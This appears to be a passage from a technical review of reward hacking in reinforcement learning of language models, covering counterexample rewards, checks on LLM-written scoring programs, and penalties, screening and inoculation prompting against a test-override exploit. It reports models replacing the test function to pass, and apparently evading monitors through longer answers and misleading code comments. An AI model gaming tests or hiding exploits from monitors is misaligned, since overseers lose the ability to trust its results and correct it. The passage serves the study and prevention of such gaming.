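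Deng and colleagues then moved most of the reward from the verdict to a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The model writes a short generator for the input, and separate software checks it.

| Achievement on an incorrect program | Credit |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input obeys the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
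| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

An answer of "wrong" with an input that the program handles correctly now earns 0.20. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.0 without evidence, because failing to find a counterexample can't prove that the program is right.

This leaves a smaller incentive to guess. Suppose the model has searched for a bug without finding one and estimates a probability p that the program is correct. Accepting the program earns an average reward of p, while rejecting it with a harmless input earns about 0.2 × (1 − p), so accepting has the higher expected reward whenever p is above about 1/6.

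Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a wrong program. On the harder test programs, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8 to 81.0 percent, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7 to 62.9 percent. They left the penalty out of the final version, which reached 87.4 percent accuracy on its verdicts, up from 71.4 percent before training, and found a counterexample for 62.7 percent of wrong programs, up from 40.6 percent.

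### Checking the checks

A gate may also check nothing. This is a particular risk when language models write the gates, as in *CUA-GYM*. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create 32,112 tasks for models that operate a computer, each with its own program for scoring the result.

One agent prepares the starting state of the computer and a solved version of the task. Another writes the scoring program from the task description, without access to the scripts that produced the solved version. With access, it might write a program that checks for the steps in those scripts instead of the result the user asked for. The scoring program has to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the solved one.

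The software also scans each scoring program for signs of an empty check. It rejects programs that set a success flag without calculating anything, return a fixed score, give credit just because a file exists, or replace a check with a comment such as "assume X is correct". The two agents get up to five rounds to produce a version that passes.

Testing a scoring program on only the starting state and the solution can catch one that always gives full marks, but it can miss one that is too loose. Suppose the task is to make the totals row of a spreadsheet bold, and the program checks only whether any cell is bold. It gives 0 at the start and 1 to the solution, but it also gives 1 to an agent that makes the whole sheet bold. A later stage has a strong model attempt the tasks and compares the program's score with a judgment based on the final screen, which could expose some of these cases. Wang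 and colleagues acknowledge that loose checks can remain, and they don't measure how much gaming the scan prevents.

The same test works for any cascade. Before training, the designer can run every gate on an empty output, a stub, a correct solution and a plausible but wrong solution. The wrong solution is the most useful for finding loose checks, because a loose check may still score the other three correctly.

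### Penalties, screening and prompts

If a known shortcut can't be closed, a monitor can flag outputs that use it. *Steering RL Training* provides the most direct comparison of ways to handle flagged outputs. It trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one.

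The reward was 0.5 for the right format and another 3.0 for passing the tests. Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 updates. The trained models gamed the tests 79 percent of the time, and in another 14 percent of cases they solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

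The project compared three countermeasures, with three runs of each version:

- **Penalty:** subtract 3.0 from the reward of a flagged output.
- **Screening:** leave flagged outputs out of the update.
- **Inoculation prompting:** train with a prompt that permits the exploit, then remove it.

With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept gaming at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, though the researchers couldn't explain why. Some gaming probably remained under screening because correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in training, so the tendency to replace it kept growing.

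Real monitors make mistakes. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80 percent of the time during training. Using it as a penalty still kept gaming at zero in all three runs, but when it was used for screening, one of three runs learned to game. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, caught 85 to 95 percent of the gaming but was right about half the time. Using it as a penalty still gave protection, but two of three screening runs learned to game, and both methods noticeably reduced the model's programming ability.

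Across all the monitors, gaming rose above 20 percent in one of 15 penalty runs and four of 15 screening runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty teaches the model to avoid good programs that the monitor wrongly flags, while screening only discards them.

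Inoculation prompting gave modest and inconsistent protection. In some runs the model rarely gamed the tests afterward, while in others it did so almost every time. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most. The project didn't test whether the prompts prevented wider misbehavior, which was their purpose in Anthropic's study.

### How large a penalty has to be

The one penalty run that failed shows how to calculate the size of the penalty needed. Its monitor was right 90 percent of the time. A gamed answer earned 3.5 if it escaped detection and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so training favored gaming over honest failure.

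In general, if R is the reward for passing the tests and d is the chance of detection, gaming earns less than an honest failure only if:

penalty > R / d

Here the penalty would have to exceed 3.33, or 6 if the detection rate were 50 percent. A penalty equal to R, as in this project, is always too small if the monitor misses any gaming. Most penalty runs succeeded anyway, perhaps because gaming stayed too rare to spread. Increasing the penalty would also take more reward from good programs that the monitor wrongly flags, since they lose just as much.

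Screening fails in a different way. In one run, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of the samples. This left few for each update, and because correct answers were rare, the gamed samples it missed had most of the influence. Gaming then became the dominant behavior within a few updates. The log should therefore also include the share of samples that screening removes.

### When gaming becomes harder to see

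Penalizing or removing detected gaming also rewards gaming that the monitor misses. In the runs where the model learned to game, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose.

In one screening run with the Claude judge, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs. The judge was much less accurate on long answers, so the added length helped gamed programs escape detection. In a screening run with the probe, later answers had more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. *Steering RL Training* treats both cases as tentative, since each comes from a single run and the model may have changed for other reasons. But it cites earlier experiments in which models learned to evade probes and monitors that read their reasoning. In a related case, the KL penalty in the UK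 experiments made exploits less visible in Olmo 32B's reasoning.

A falling number of flags can therefore mean that gaming has stopped or that the monitor can no longer detect it. A designer can tell the two apart only with a check that doesn't affect training, such as the stricter tests that Hu and colleagues kept out of their reward or the expert review of AuXSpec's specifications. Training puts no direct pressure on the policy to game such a check. The check should also work differently from the training monitor, because an output that gets past one language-model judge may well get past another.
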